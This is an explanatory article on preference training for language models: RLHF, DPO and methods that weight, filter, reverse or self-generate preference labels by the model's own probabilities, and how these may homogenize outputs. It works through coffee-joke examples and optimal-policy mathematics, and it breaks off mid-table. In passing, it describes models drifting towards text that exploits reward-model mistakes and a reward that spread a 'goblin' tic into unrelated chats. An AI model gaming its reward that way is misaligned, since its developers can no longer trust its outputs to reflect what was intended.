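# Likelihood-weighted preference training and the homogenization of model outputs

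## How preference training works and what narrowing means

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then adjust the model to produce answers like the preferred ones more often. This stage is responsible for much of chatbots' usefulness, but it may also cause some of their sameness, because models usually give less varied answers after it than before.

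A model can keep giving the same answer to a request that has many good ones. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and each time said that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. When the model was asked for five jokes with a probability beside each, its answers included an espresso pun, a latte in therapy and a cold brew on its gap year. The other jokes were still in the model, but a plain request no longer produced them. Similarly, when asked to name a US state, the model answered California 95% of the time, although there are fifty correct answers.

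Some training methods give extra weight to feedback on answers that the model already finds probable. Others discard feedback that disagrees with what the model would have predicted. Here, "likelihood-weighted preference training" refers to the whole family of such methods, not to one algorithm. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, groups several of them, including weighted preference optimization, as "policy-aware reweighting". If a rater's vote for an unusual joke counts for less, the model may stop telling unusual jokes.

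### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, one is added to the text, and the process repeats. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues text plausibly, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks.

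The method used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models became the standard recipe. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the base model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, they trained the language model on 31,000 prompts to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

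The later steps use preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two answers and a label for the winner. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer need not be right or even good, only better than the other one. Some raters also record how strongly they prefer it, for instance on an eight-step scale. Developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser before training, which removes the difference between a slight preference and a strong one.

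To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden reward r and makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend on the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, raters split evenly. If A's reward is higher by 1, they pick A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Developers fit the reward model to maximize the probability of the collected labels under this formula. Suppose two coffee jokes are equally funny, but 55 raters in 100 pick the one that sounds familiar. The fitted gap is then about 0.2 in favour of the familiar joke, and the formula does not separate a taste for the familiar from a difference in quality.

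### The penalty for moving away from the prior

Training a model against a reward learned from preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a brake, the model would drift towards whatever text gets the highest score, including text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The usual objective therefore subtracts a cost:

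maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, meaning the model in training with its current distribution over answers. y is an answer drawn from the policy, and E is the average over such answers. The prior, π_ref, is the distribution of the reference model, normally the model as it was after SFT. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

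*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers. However, the variety it protects is that of the reference model's distribution, which may itself be uneven. If the policy comes to tell one joke half the time, that joke adds 0.35 to the KL term when the reference model told it a quarter of the time, and 4.26 when the reference model told it once in ten thousand. A rare joke therefore needs a much larger reward to become common, and the exact solution of the objective gives the precise relation.

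### Training on pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to do without the separate reward model. In their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy's own departure from the prior plays the part of the reward: an answer's implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so an answer scores well if training has made it more probable than it was. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each pair in which A beat B:

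loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss means raising A and lowering B relative to their starting values.

DPO already gives a preference pair more weight when the implicit rewards rank its answers in the wrong order. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a cruder version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same weight, however improbable its answers. Likelihood weighting gives pairs different weights even at this point, depending on how probable their answers are.

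DPO often uses a fixed collection of answer pairs, many of them written by other, stronger models, so much of the policy's training uses answers it would rarely give. According to Song, this mismatch biases what the policy learns, and giving unlikely answers less weight reduces the bias.

Preference training is now only part of what happens after pretraining. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe the open recipes of 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, and in 2026 several developers began to train specialist models and merge them into one. Repetition in a finished model's outputs may come from any of these stages.

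### Likelihood, and why length matters

The likelihood of an answer is the probability that a model assigns to its whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that, after the set-up of the police joke, a model assigns the three words of "It got mugged" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The likelihood is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Adding "on Monday morning", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, lowers the likelihood to 0.0002, a hundredth of what it was. The likelihood falls because the sentence has more words, even though it is hardly stranger than the shorter one.

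Averaging per token removes most of this effect. This means taking the logarithm of each token's probability, averaging the logarithms and converting the average back to a probability. The short sentence then comes to about 0.27 per token and the long one to about 0.24. Zhang and colleagues use the per-token log-likelihood under a base model as a proxy for how typical a text is. They reason that a model trained on a vast body of writing gives high probability to the kind of text people usually write.

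A joke may have a low likelihood because it is original, or because it is garbled, off the subject or in the wrong language. A weight computed from likelihood alone treats all of these cases alike, and much of the disagreement over such weighting is about which of them makes up most of the improbable feedback.

### Three things that "narrowing" can mean

Narrowing can mean that one model gives fewer distinct answers, that its answers shift towards the conventional (what most people would have said), or that different models come to resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) separates the first, "intra-model repetition", from the third, "inter-model homogeneity", but leaves out conventionality. Mode collapse is extreme repetition within one model, in which one or a few of the many good answers take nearly all the probability. Homogenization is a looser word for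 growing similarity, either within a model or across models and their users.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Two models start out telling four coffee jokes in the same proportions, shown below. Everyone knows the mugging joke, but hardly anyone knows the one about the gap year. Each model is then trained differently.

| Share of answers | Both models before | Model A after | Model B after |
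|---|---|---|---|
| Mugged | 40% | 91% | 3% |
| Espresso pun | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| Latte in therapy | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Gap year | 10% | 3% | 91% |
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The effective number in the last row is the number of equally common jokes that would give the same spread. Both models have lost the same amount of variety, but only A has become more conventional, because B now favors the oddest of the four jokes. The models have also become less similar: the chance that they tell the same joke has fallen from 30% to 6%. Conventionality can also rise without a loss of variety. A model that went from favoring the gap year joke as B does to favoring the mugging joke as A does would become far more conventional but stay exactly as repetitive.

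Model B has a counterpart in practice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward scored answers with the creature words above answers to the same task without them. The habit then spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen that personality. OpenAI counted words and did not measure the overall variety of answers, so the case is evidence only of concentration on one unconventional tic.

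Names in fiction are a similar case. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages and computed the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories share a name. This chance averaged 7.3% with ordinary prompting. A few names, such as Elara and Elias, come up again and again. Each model repeats names heavily, but its favourites only partly overlap with those of other models.

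### How researchers measure variety

Five measures recur in the research:

- **Distinct n-grams** is the number of different runs of n words in a set of answers, divided by the total number of runs, and it registers variety of wording.
- **Embedding distance** is the average distance between answers after a separate network has turned each into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning.
- **The Vendi score** uses the similarities among all the answers to compute an effective number, so that, as *The Vendi Score* (2022) explains, a score of m means as much diversity as m completely dissimilar items.
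- **Entropy** measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers, and its exponential is the effective number in the table above.
- **Pass@k** is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 on prompts for short stories. The finished reasoning model's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more alike in meaning. A length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

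*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) helps explain such conflicts by splitting diversity into variety (how many kinds of item there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). In the table of jokes, only the balance changes. The variety stays the same because all four jokes remain in every column.

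An effective number also depends on what one counts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and found that 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons was still 6.2, largely because some models listed several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.9.

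Unlike the other four measures, pass@k counts variety only when it leads to a correct answer. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 solved 56% of grade-school math problems on one attempt, while the finished reasoning model solved 93%. Given sixteen attempts, every version solved between 94% and 97%. Training made correct answers more reliable, and losing variety that consisted of wrong answers did no harm.

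None of the five measures detects a shift towards convention, so each would give models A and B the same or nearly the same score. Telling the models apart requires an outside standard of what is usual. The choice of standard matters because what is probable for a model can be rare among people. *Antislop* (2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by the model gemma-3-12b with human text and found that the name Elara appeared 85,513 times as often in the model's writing.

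## Ways of weighting or filtering feedback by the model's own probabilities

When a model assigns low probability to a piece of feedback, developers have given that feedback less weight, dropped it, reversed it, or replaced the raters' labels with the model's own. They wanted to get more out of answers written by other models or to protect training from mistaken labels, aims that had little to do with variety. The main experiments therefore measured how accurate the trained models were, or how often a judge preferred their answers, and not how varied the answers were. The methods still differ in ways that matter for variety, especially in whether a vote for an unusual answer counts for less than a vote against it.

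### Giving probable pairs more weight

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, wanted preference data written by other models to work more like the policy's own answers. Their method, weighted preference optimization (WPO), rests on a thought experiment. The model in training writes two answers to a prompt, again and again. Whenever the existing dataset happens to contain those two answers, the pair goes into a new dataset with its label, and all other pairs go in the bin. Answers that the model often writes would dominate the new dataset, and each pair would appear in proportion to the product of its two answers' probabilities. Nobody needs to carry this out, because training on the new dataset is equivalent to training on the old one with each pair's loss multiplied by that product:

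loss = w(A) · w(B) · (DPO loss of the pair)

As before, A is the winner and B the loser, and w(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer y. The weights change as the model changes, but each training step treats them as constants. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by making both answers less probable.

Whole-answer probabilities are tiny and vary enormously, so Zhou and colleagues replaced them with the per-token average:

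w(y) = exp( (1/|y|) · Σ log π(y_t) )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and π(y_t) is the probability of each token given the ones before it. The averaging makes the weighting far milder. If two answers have 100 tokens each, with an average probability per token of 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second, the model would write the first about five billion times as often, but the first answer's weight is only 1.25 times as large. The averaged weight therefore doesn't exactly reproduce the thought experiment.

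A further correction, called sampled alignment, deals with differences between prompts. A model is confident about the next word in some contexts and spreads its probability widely in others, so even its own answers would get unequal weights. WPO divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens, which is the probability that a randomly sampled token would have on average:

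w(y) = exp( (1/|y|) · Σ log[ π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)² ] )

If ten next words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.1, and the ratio is 1. A word with a probability of 1 also has a ratio of 1. Requests with many possible answers, such as a request for a joke, therefore do not lose weight merely because the model spreads its probability over many words. The correction still gives a rare word little weight when another word is much more likely. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, their ratios are 1.10 and 0.12.

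For the main test, the researchers trained on about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automated judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. WPO without sampled alignment reached only 22.0% on the Mistral model. DPO's scores fell sharply after two passes through the data, while WPO's remained stable over five. When the training data included the Llama model's own answers, its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, was lower with WPO (66.7%) than with DPO (75.1%).

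WPO gives a pair the same weight whichever answer won, so it reduces the weight of votes for and against an unusual answer equally. Suppose, ignoring sampled alignment, that the mugging joke has a per-token probability of 0.5 and the gap year joke 0.2. A comparison between them has a weight of 0.10. A comparison of two jokes as common as the mugging joke would have a weight of 0.25, and a comparison of two as rare as the gap year joke 0.04, so the model learns mostly from comparisons between answers it already tends to give.

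Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of only one of the two answers. With the winner's probability, a vote for the mugging joke has a weight of 0.5 and a vote for the gap year joke 0.2. This version discounts votes for unusual answers most directly, and it did worse than unweighted DPO in most settings. With the loser's probability, the weights are reversed, so a vote for the unusual joke counts more, and this did about as well as full WPO. Most of the benefit seems to come from teaching the model to avoid bad answers it is likely to give, and little from giving more weight to votes for answers it already favours. A developer could therefore get most of WPO's gains without discounting votes for unusual answers.

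### Dropping pairs that are hard to predict

A year later, WPO served as a baseline for a method that discards some feedback entirely. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. To check first that difficulty is a stable property, they recorded the training step after which a model reliably ranked the two answers in the labelled order for each of 300 test pairs. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs with different training data.

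Recording this step for a whole dataset would be expensive, so their method, Selective DPO, uses a cheaper score:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO. Do this three times, which gives six models.
2. Compute the DPO loss of every pair under the three models that did not train on it, and average the results.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest loss (half of the dataset in the main experiments) and train the final model on them, from easy to difficult.

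The loss is 0.13 if the winner's implicit reward is 2 higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the two are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's is 2 lower. A pair is therefore difficult when models trained on the other votes give the losing answer a higher implicit reward. An improbable answer can still make an easy pair if its win was predictable from the other votes. But if the dataset as a whole leans towards familiar jokes, the six models will learn that preference, and a vote for the gap year joke will look difficult. Selective DPO would then drop that vote and keep the opposite one.

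On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% with Mistral, compared with 24.4% for WPO and 15.1% for DPO. With Llama 3, the rates were 24.9%, 23.1% and 18.2%. Part of the gain over DPO may come from a weak DPO baseline, since Zhou and colleagues obtained 20.6% with DPO using the same Mistral model and dataset. The lead over WPO is smaller but does not depend on that baseline.

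The best share of data to keep grew with the size of the model. In experiments with Qwen 2.5 models on a smaller dataset, it was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. A filter tuned on a small model would therefore discard feedback that a larger one could use. Most of the difficult pairs were probably not simple mistakes, because a larger model should not benefit from more mistakes, and reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% did not repair the damage.

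The nine pairs printed in the paper give an idea of what the filter removes. In the easiest pairs, a plain correct answer beats a gushing one full of giggles and bounces. Near the point where performance starts to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks are more demanding, such as adding a fifteen-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. In one of the most difficult pairs, the task is to punctuate a sentence. The preferred answer punctuates it and then rambles about the Pacific coast, while the rejected answer only punctuates it. The filter therefore removes both bad labels and demanding tasks. None of the nine pairs has an original answer beating a conventional one, so they do not show how often the filter removes such pairs.

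Losing the demanding tasks lowered the Mistral model's score on GSM8K, which was 14.5% after Selective DPO and 30.4% after DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing mathematics examples and to a conversational style that broke the answer format the test requires. A modest change in the cutoff made a large difference to one kind of answer, and the general win rate did not reveal it. An unusual style of writing could disappear in the same way.

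They also found that the model trained with Selective DPO assigned a higher likelihood to its own answers than the DPO-trained model assigned to its own. They interpret this as greater confidence and fewer hallucinations. A model that produced a narrower range of answers would show the same pattern, so the result is consistent with reduced variety but does not establish it.

#### Keeping the surprising pairs instead

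Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the reverse. They use a separate model that has already been through preference training to compute the implicit reward gap between each winner and loser, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They reason from the factor σ(−β × gap), which weights each pair in DPO's gradient. The factor is 0.5 when there is no gap but close to zero when the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, so the model learns little from such a pair.

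The gap can be negative, and the method keeps the pairs with the lowest values, so it selects those with negative gaps first. In these pairs, the selecting model would have picked the rejected answer. If the model disagrees with at least a tenth of the labels, it disagrees with the label on every selected pair. The paper justifies the method only for well-labelled pairs with gaps of zero or more. It describes negative gaps as undesirable, but the selection rule does not exclude them.

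The method nevertheless worked. Qi and colleagues used four datasets to train a Llama 3.1 model with DPO. Training on the selected tenth of Skywork gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.6%, compared with 18.1% for the full dataset. On UltraFeedback, both scored 18.4%. The advantage over random selection was modest, since a random tenth scored 19.6% on Skywork and 17.5% on UltraFeedback.

They also report beating Selective DPO, with 20.6% against 17.5% on Skywork. This comparison does not settle which approach is better, because they gave Selective DPO only a tenth of the data, while its designers kept half or more. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which is not how its designers define it. Selective DPO selects pairs using models much like the one it will train, whereas Qi and colleagues use a stronger model that has already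 had preference training, and that model may handle subtle pairs that would confuse the others.

Still, both teams improved on full-data DPO in most of their comparisons, even though they favoured opposite ends of a similar ranking. It is therefore hard to argue that predictable feedback is generally good and surprising feedback generally bad. The usefulness of a surprising pair seems to depend on the model being trained, the model selecting the pairs and the quality of the dataset.

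### Treating surprising labels as mistakes

The case for filtering is strongest where labels are often wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the share of noisy pairs in preference training at 20% to 40%, counting a label as noisy if it disagrees with a better standard such as an expert's judgement. They then tested the effect of noise on small models (770 million parameters) that wrote summaries and dialogue. They treated a larger reward model's labels as correct and deliberately corrupted some of them. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but above a 40% noise rate, another ten percentage points of noise could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. A stronger KL penalty did not generally help.

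Filtering by confidence helped against some kinds of noise. The filter uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the reward gap between two answers into a confidence, then drops the pairs below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, which requires a gap of about 1.4, it removed more than half of the pairs and still improved the results when the mistakes were concentrated in close calls. It did not help against random flips, which affect clear and close cases alike. At 0.99, which requires a gap of 4.6, it made results worse for every type and rate of noise because it left too little data. These experiments overstate how well the method works, since the confidence came from the same reward model that defined the true preferences, and a filter based on the trained model's own probabilities would be less reliable.

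Such a filter might protect variety, because it drops close calls whichever answer won. When 55 raters in 100 chose the familiar one of two equally funny coffee jokes, the reward gap was 0.2. A threshold of 0.8 would remove that pair, and with it the small push towards familiarity. This works only if the reward model scores the jokes by how good they are. If it has learned to score familiar text much higher, the filter will treat votes for familiar jokes as clear cases and keep them.

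Perplexity filters use only the text, not the votes. Perplexity is the inverse of the average per-token probability, so a sentence with an average of 0.27 has a perplexity of about 3.7. Removing high-perplexity answers removes both garbled and original ones. Gao, Li and colleagues list perplexity among the proposed measures of text difficulty and note that its reliability is disputed.

#### Reversing a label

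Posterior label correction goes a step further than filtering. In Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, a pair that contradicts the model's expectations may be turned around, so that the model learns to prefer the answer that lost. The method sorts every pair, by degrees, into three states: clean (the label is right), flip (it is the wrong way round) and tie (the pair favours neither answer). It works as follows:

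1. Compute the implicit reward gap between winner and loser under the model in training.
2. Compare it with a running average of recent gaps, and express the difference in standard deviations as z.
3. Score the three states. The clean score rises with z, the flip score falls with z, and the tie score is highest when z is near zero. Convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Mix three losses by these weights: ordinary DPO for clean, DPO with winner and loser exchanged for flip, and a loss that discourages any large gap for tie.

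With equal starting weights and the method's temperature settings at 1, a pair with z = −2 gets a flip weight of 0.96, while at z = 0 each state gets a weight of one third. Because z is relative to the average gap, a pair can lean towards flip even when the model mildly agrees with its label. Training can amplify early errors, so the method begins with plain DPO and later applies corrections only to the extent that one state clearly dominates.

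Cho and colleagues tested the method in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. On average, its answers beat DPO's in 60.5% of comparisons, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Most of the benefit came from reversing labels. In an experiment with a small Qwen model, the average win rate was 59.0% for the full method, 51.6% without the flip state, and 53.4% when the method only reduced the weight of doubtful pairs. On two datasets with fairly clean labels, it barely improved on DPO, winning 50.6% and 50.2% of comparisons on average. After the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in those datasets, it won 72.3% and 69.5%. This is good evidence that the method corrects for artificially flipped labels.

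It is harder to tell whether the method also "repairs" legitimate dissent. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. The unflipped pairs surely include some real mistakes, but the method could not distinguish these from the votes of a rater with uncommon taste. The researchers also compared the flip weights on clean data with the verdicts of an independent reward model. In 78% of cases, a pair whose label conflicted with the reward model's verdict had a higher flip weight than a pair whose label matched it. This agreement is informative only to the extent that the two models have different biases. If both favour typical text, both will go against a vote for something unusual. The paper acknowledges that the signal may similarly fail when the policy and its reference model share systematic errors.

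The tie state offers some protection. On a dataset with several human votes per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 when raters were unanimous, 0.090 when they were split, and 0.100 when most called a tie. The weights rise in the expected order, but the differences are small, so the method only slightly softens its treatment of questions on which people disagree.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, note that a pair the model barely ranks correctly may be an informative hard case or may have a bad label. To test how stable each ranking is, they shift the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in a batch, then give less weight to the pairs whose gaps shrink most. With 20% of labels flipped, a Mistral model trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 27.8%, compared with 25.1% for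 the same kind of training without the stability test. The method at least tests something other than whether a vote was surprising, although a stable ranking can also reflect a prejudice.

### Letting the model supply the labels

If a model can correct some of its raters' labels, it may be able to supply all of them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* because human labels become less useful as models take on tasks that people cannot judge reliably. A pretrained model already has some grasp of concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so the researchers looked for a way to draw these out without human labels.

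Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that fits together best according to the pretrained model. It scores a labelled dataset D as:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(label i | example i, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how easily the model can guess each label after seeing the rest. The constant α sets how much this counts relative to the contradictions. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, one marks answer A as better than B and the other marks B as better than A. Without the check for contradictions, the algorithm could make all the labels easy to predict by giving every example the same one. It nearly always did this on preference data when the researchers removed the check.

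Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It accepts the change if the score rises and occasionally even if the score falls, which lets it correct early mistakes later. It accepts changes that lower the score less and less often as the search continues.

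Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels were nearly as accurate as models trained on correct labels in two tests. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% when judging solutions to mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% on common misconceptions. The third test used Alpaca, a dataset of paired answers to user requests, and the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless answer. Models trained on ICM's labels reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels.

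In the Alpaca experiment, each human training label came from one person, whereas the correct answers in the test were majority votes among four. The test therefore counts an individual's disagreement with the majority as an error, even if the person meant it. ICM's advantage shows that the model's own helpfulness labels predict the majority vote better than a model trained on single votes does. This is useful where the majority is right and the individual careless, but where people have different tastes, it means that the model's labels are closer to the conventional view.

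Wen and colleagues then applied a version of the method to a commercial-scale model. They used a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on production-grade human labels. A Claude 4 Opus reward model then scored both assistants' answers. The two did equally well on average, though the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. So a model's own judgement can replace human preferences in training a general assistant, at least when another model from the same developer scores the results.

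#### The poem test

The researchers also designed a task that ICM could not solve, based on an imagined person who really likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and that poem always counted as the better one. The instructions asked only which poem was better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than guessing.

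ICM was certain to fail, because nothing in the task hinted at the sun. The test still isolates something that human labels contribute, because a private taste can enter training only through the votes of the person who has it. A person would infer a simple and perfectly consistent rule such as "prefer the poem about the sun" from a few examples. ICM cannot find this rule, because it searches for labels that fit the model's existing standard for a good poem, and the sun is not part of that standard. Wen and colleagues describe such a concept as not "salient" to the model.

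The experiment did not train a model to write poems, so it does not show that ICM makes poems more alike, but it does show which kind of feedback is at risk. The researchers expect people to still write the principles that the model applies and check that it interprets them as intended. That would work for a taste that someone can put into words, but not for one that a rater can express only by choosing.

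### Whether the winner matters

A rule that ignores which answer won may reduce what the model learns about unusual answers, but it treats votes for and against them the same way. A rule that depends on the winner can remove the votes for an unusual answer and keep the votes against it, or do the opposite.

| Method | What it changes | Whose probabilities it uses | Does the effect depend on which answer won? |
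|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | The weight of each pair | The model in training | No |
| Selective DPO | Which pairs remain | Six models trained on halves of the same data, relative to the SFT model | Yes: it drops pairs with a surprising winner |
| Small-gap selection | Which pairs remain | A separate model with preference training, relative to its SFT version | Yes: it keeps pairs with a surprising winner |
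| Confidence filter | Which pairs remain | None directly: it uses a reward model's scores | No: it drops close calls |
| PLC-DPO | The direction and strength of each label | The model in training, relative to the reference model | Yes: it can reverse a surprising label |
| ICM | The labels themselves | The pretrained model's probability for each label, given the others | No rater picks a winner: the model does |

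## What the mathematics predicts

This section considers what answers each of these methods would produce if training worked perfectly. The standard objective has an exact solution, which can be used to compare rewarding an answer for being likely with giving likely pairs more weight. The two sound similar but have different effects. The coffee-joke calculations below are illustrations and do not come from the cited papers.

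### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual objective is to maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Suppose that the model could give any probability to any answer and that training found the best possible policy. That policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put the result into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

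β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. A smaller β strengthens the evidence. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Like Rafailov and colleagues, they argue that the penalty preserves variety, because without it the best policy gives only the highest-reward answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

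GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw a much gloomier conclusion from the same formula. Comparing two answers shows how both views can be right:

log[π*(A)/π*(B)] = log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β

If A and B have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so plain RLHF preserves their prior ratio whatever the value of β. If the mugging joke was four times as common as an equally good gap year joke, it stays four times as common. Likewise, if every correct solution to a mathematics problem earns a reward of 1, a rare correct method does not become more common relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the KL penalty, which some researchers recommend to increase diversity, does not change this.

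Exact ties are unusual, however, and small differences in reward can have enormous effects. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as probable as another that was equally likely before training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds in the votes, so training multiplies the prior ratio between two answers by those odds raised to the power 1/β. A 55 to 45 split in favour of the familiar joke multiplies its odds by 1.2 when β is 1 and by 7.4 when β is 0.1. With β at 0.1, a prior ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 30 to 1.

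A weak penalty can also help a rare answer if raters prefer it. To become as likely as a more common answer, it needs a reward advantage of β times the logarithm of the prior ratio. Suppose the reference model produces one joke once in ten thousand times and another a quarter of the time. To become equally likely, the rare joke needs 99.96% of the votes when β is 1, but only 69% when β is 0.1. Lowering β thus increases the influence of the votes, and of any small bias in them, relative to the prior.

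### Rewarding an answer for being likely

In Zhang and colleagues' account of mode collapse, the bias is a preference for typical text. They split the reward into the answer's true usefulness and a bonus for its likelihood:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The constant α measures how much raters value typicality for its own sake. (A further term depends only on the prompt and has no effect on which answer wins.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

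π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

In the exponent 1 + α/β, the 1 comes from the KL penalty and α/β comes from the bonus. If α is positive, training raises the prior to a power above 1, so common answers become more likely relative to equally good rare ones. The formula holds whatever the source of the bonus, including when developers add the likelihood on purpose. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies the extreme case in which log-likelihood is the entire reward, so α is 1 and r_true is zero. In that case, the policy converges on the single most likely answer as β approaches zero.

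Suppose three equally good answers have prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When α equals β, γ is 2, which squares each probability, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives the second column of results below. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy.

| | α = 0 | α = β | α = 4β | α = −β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening exponent γ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
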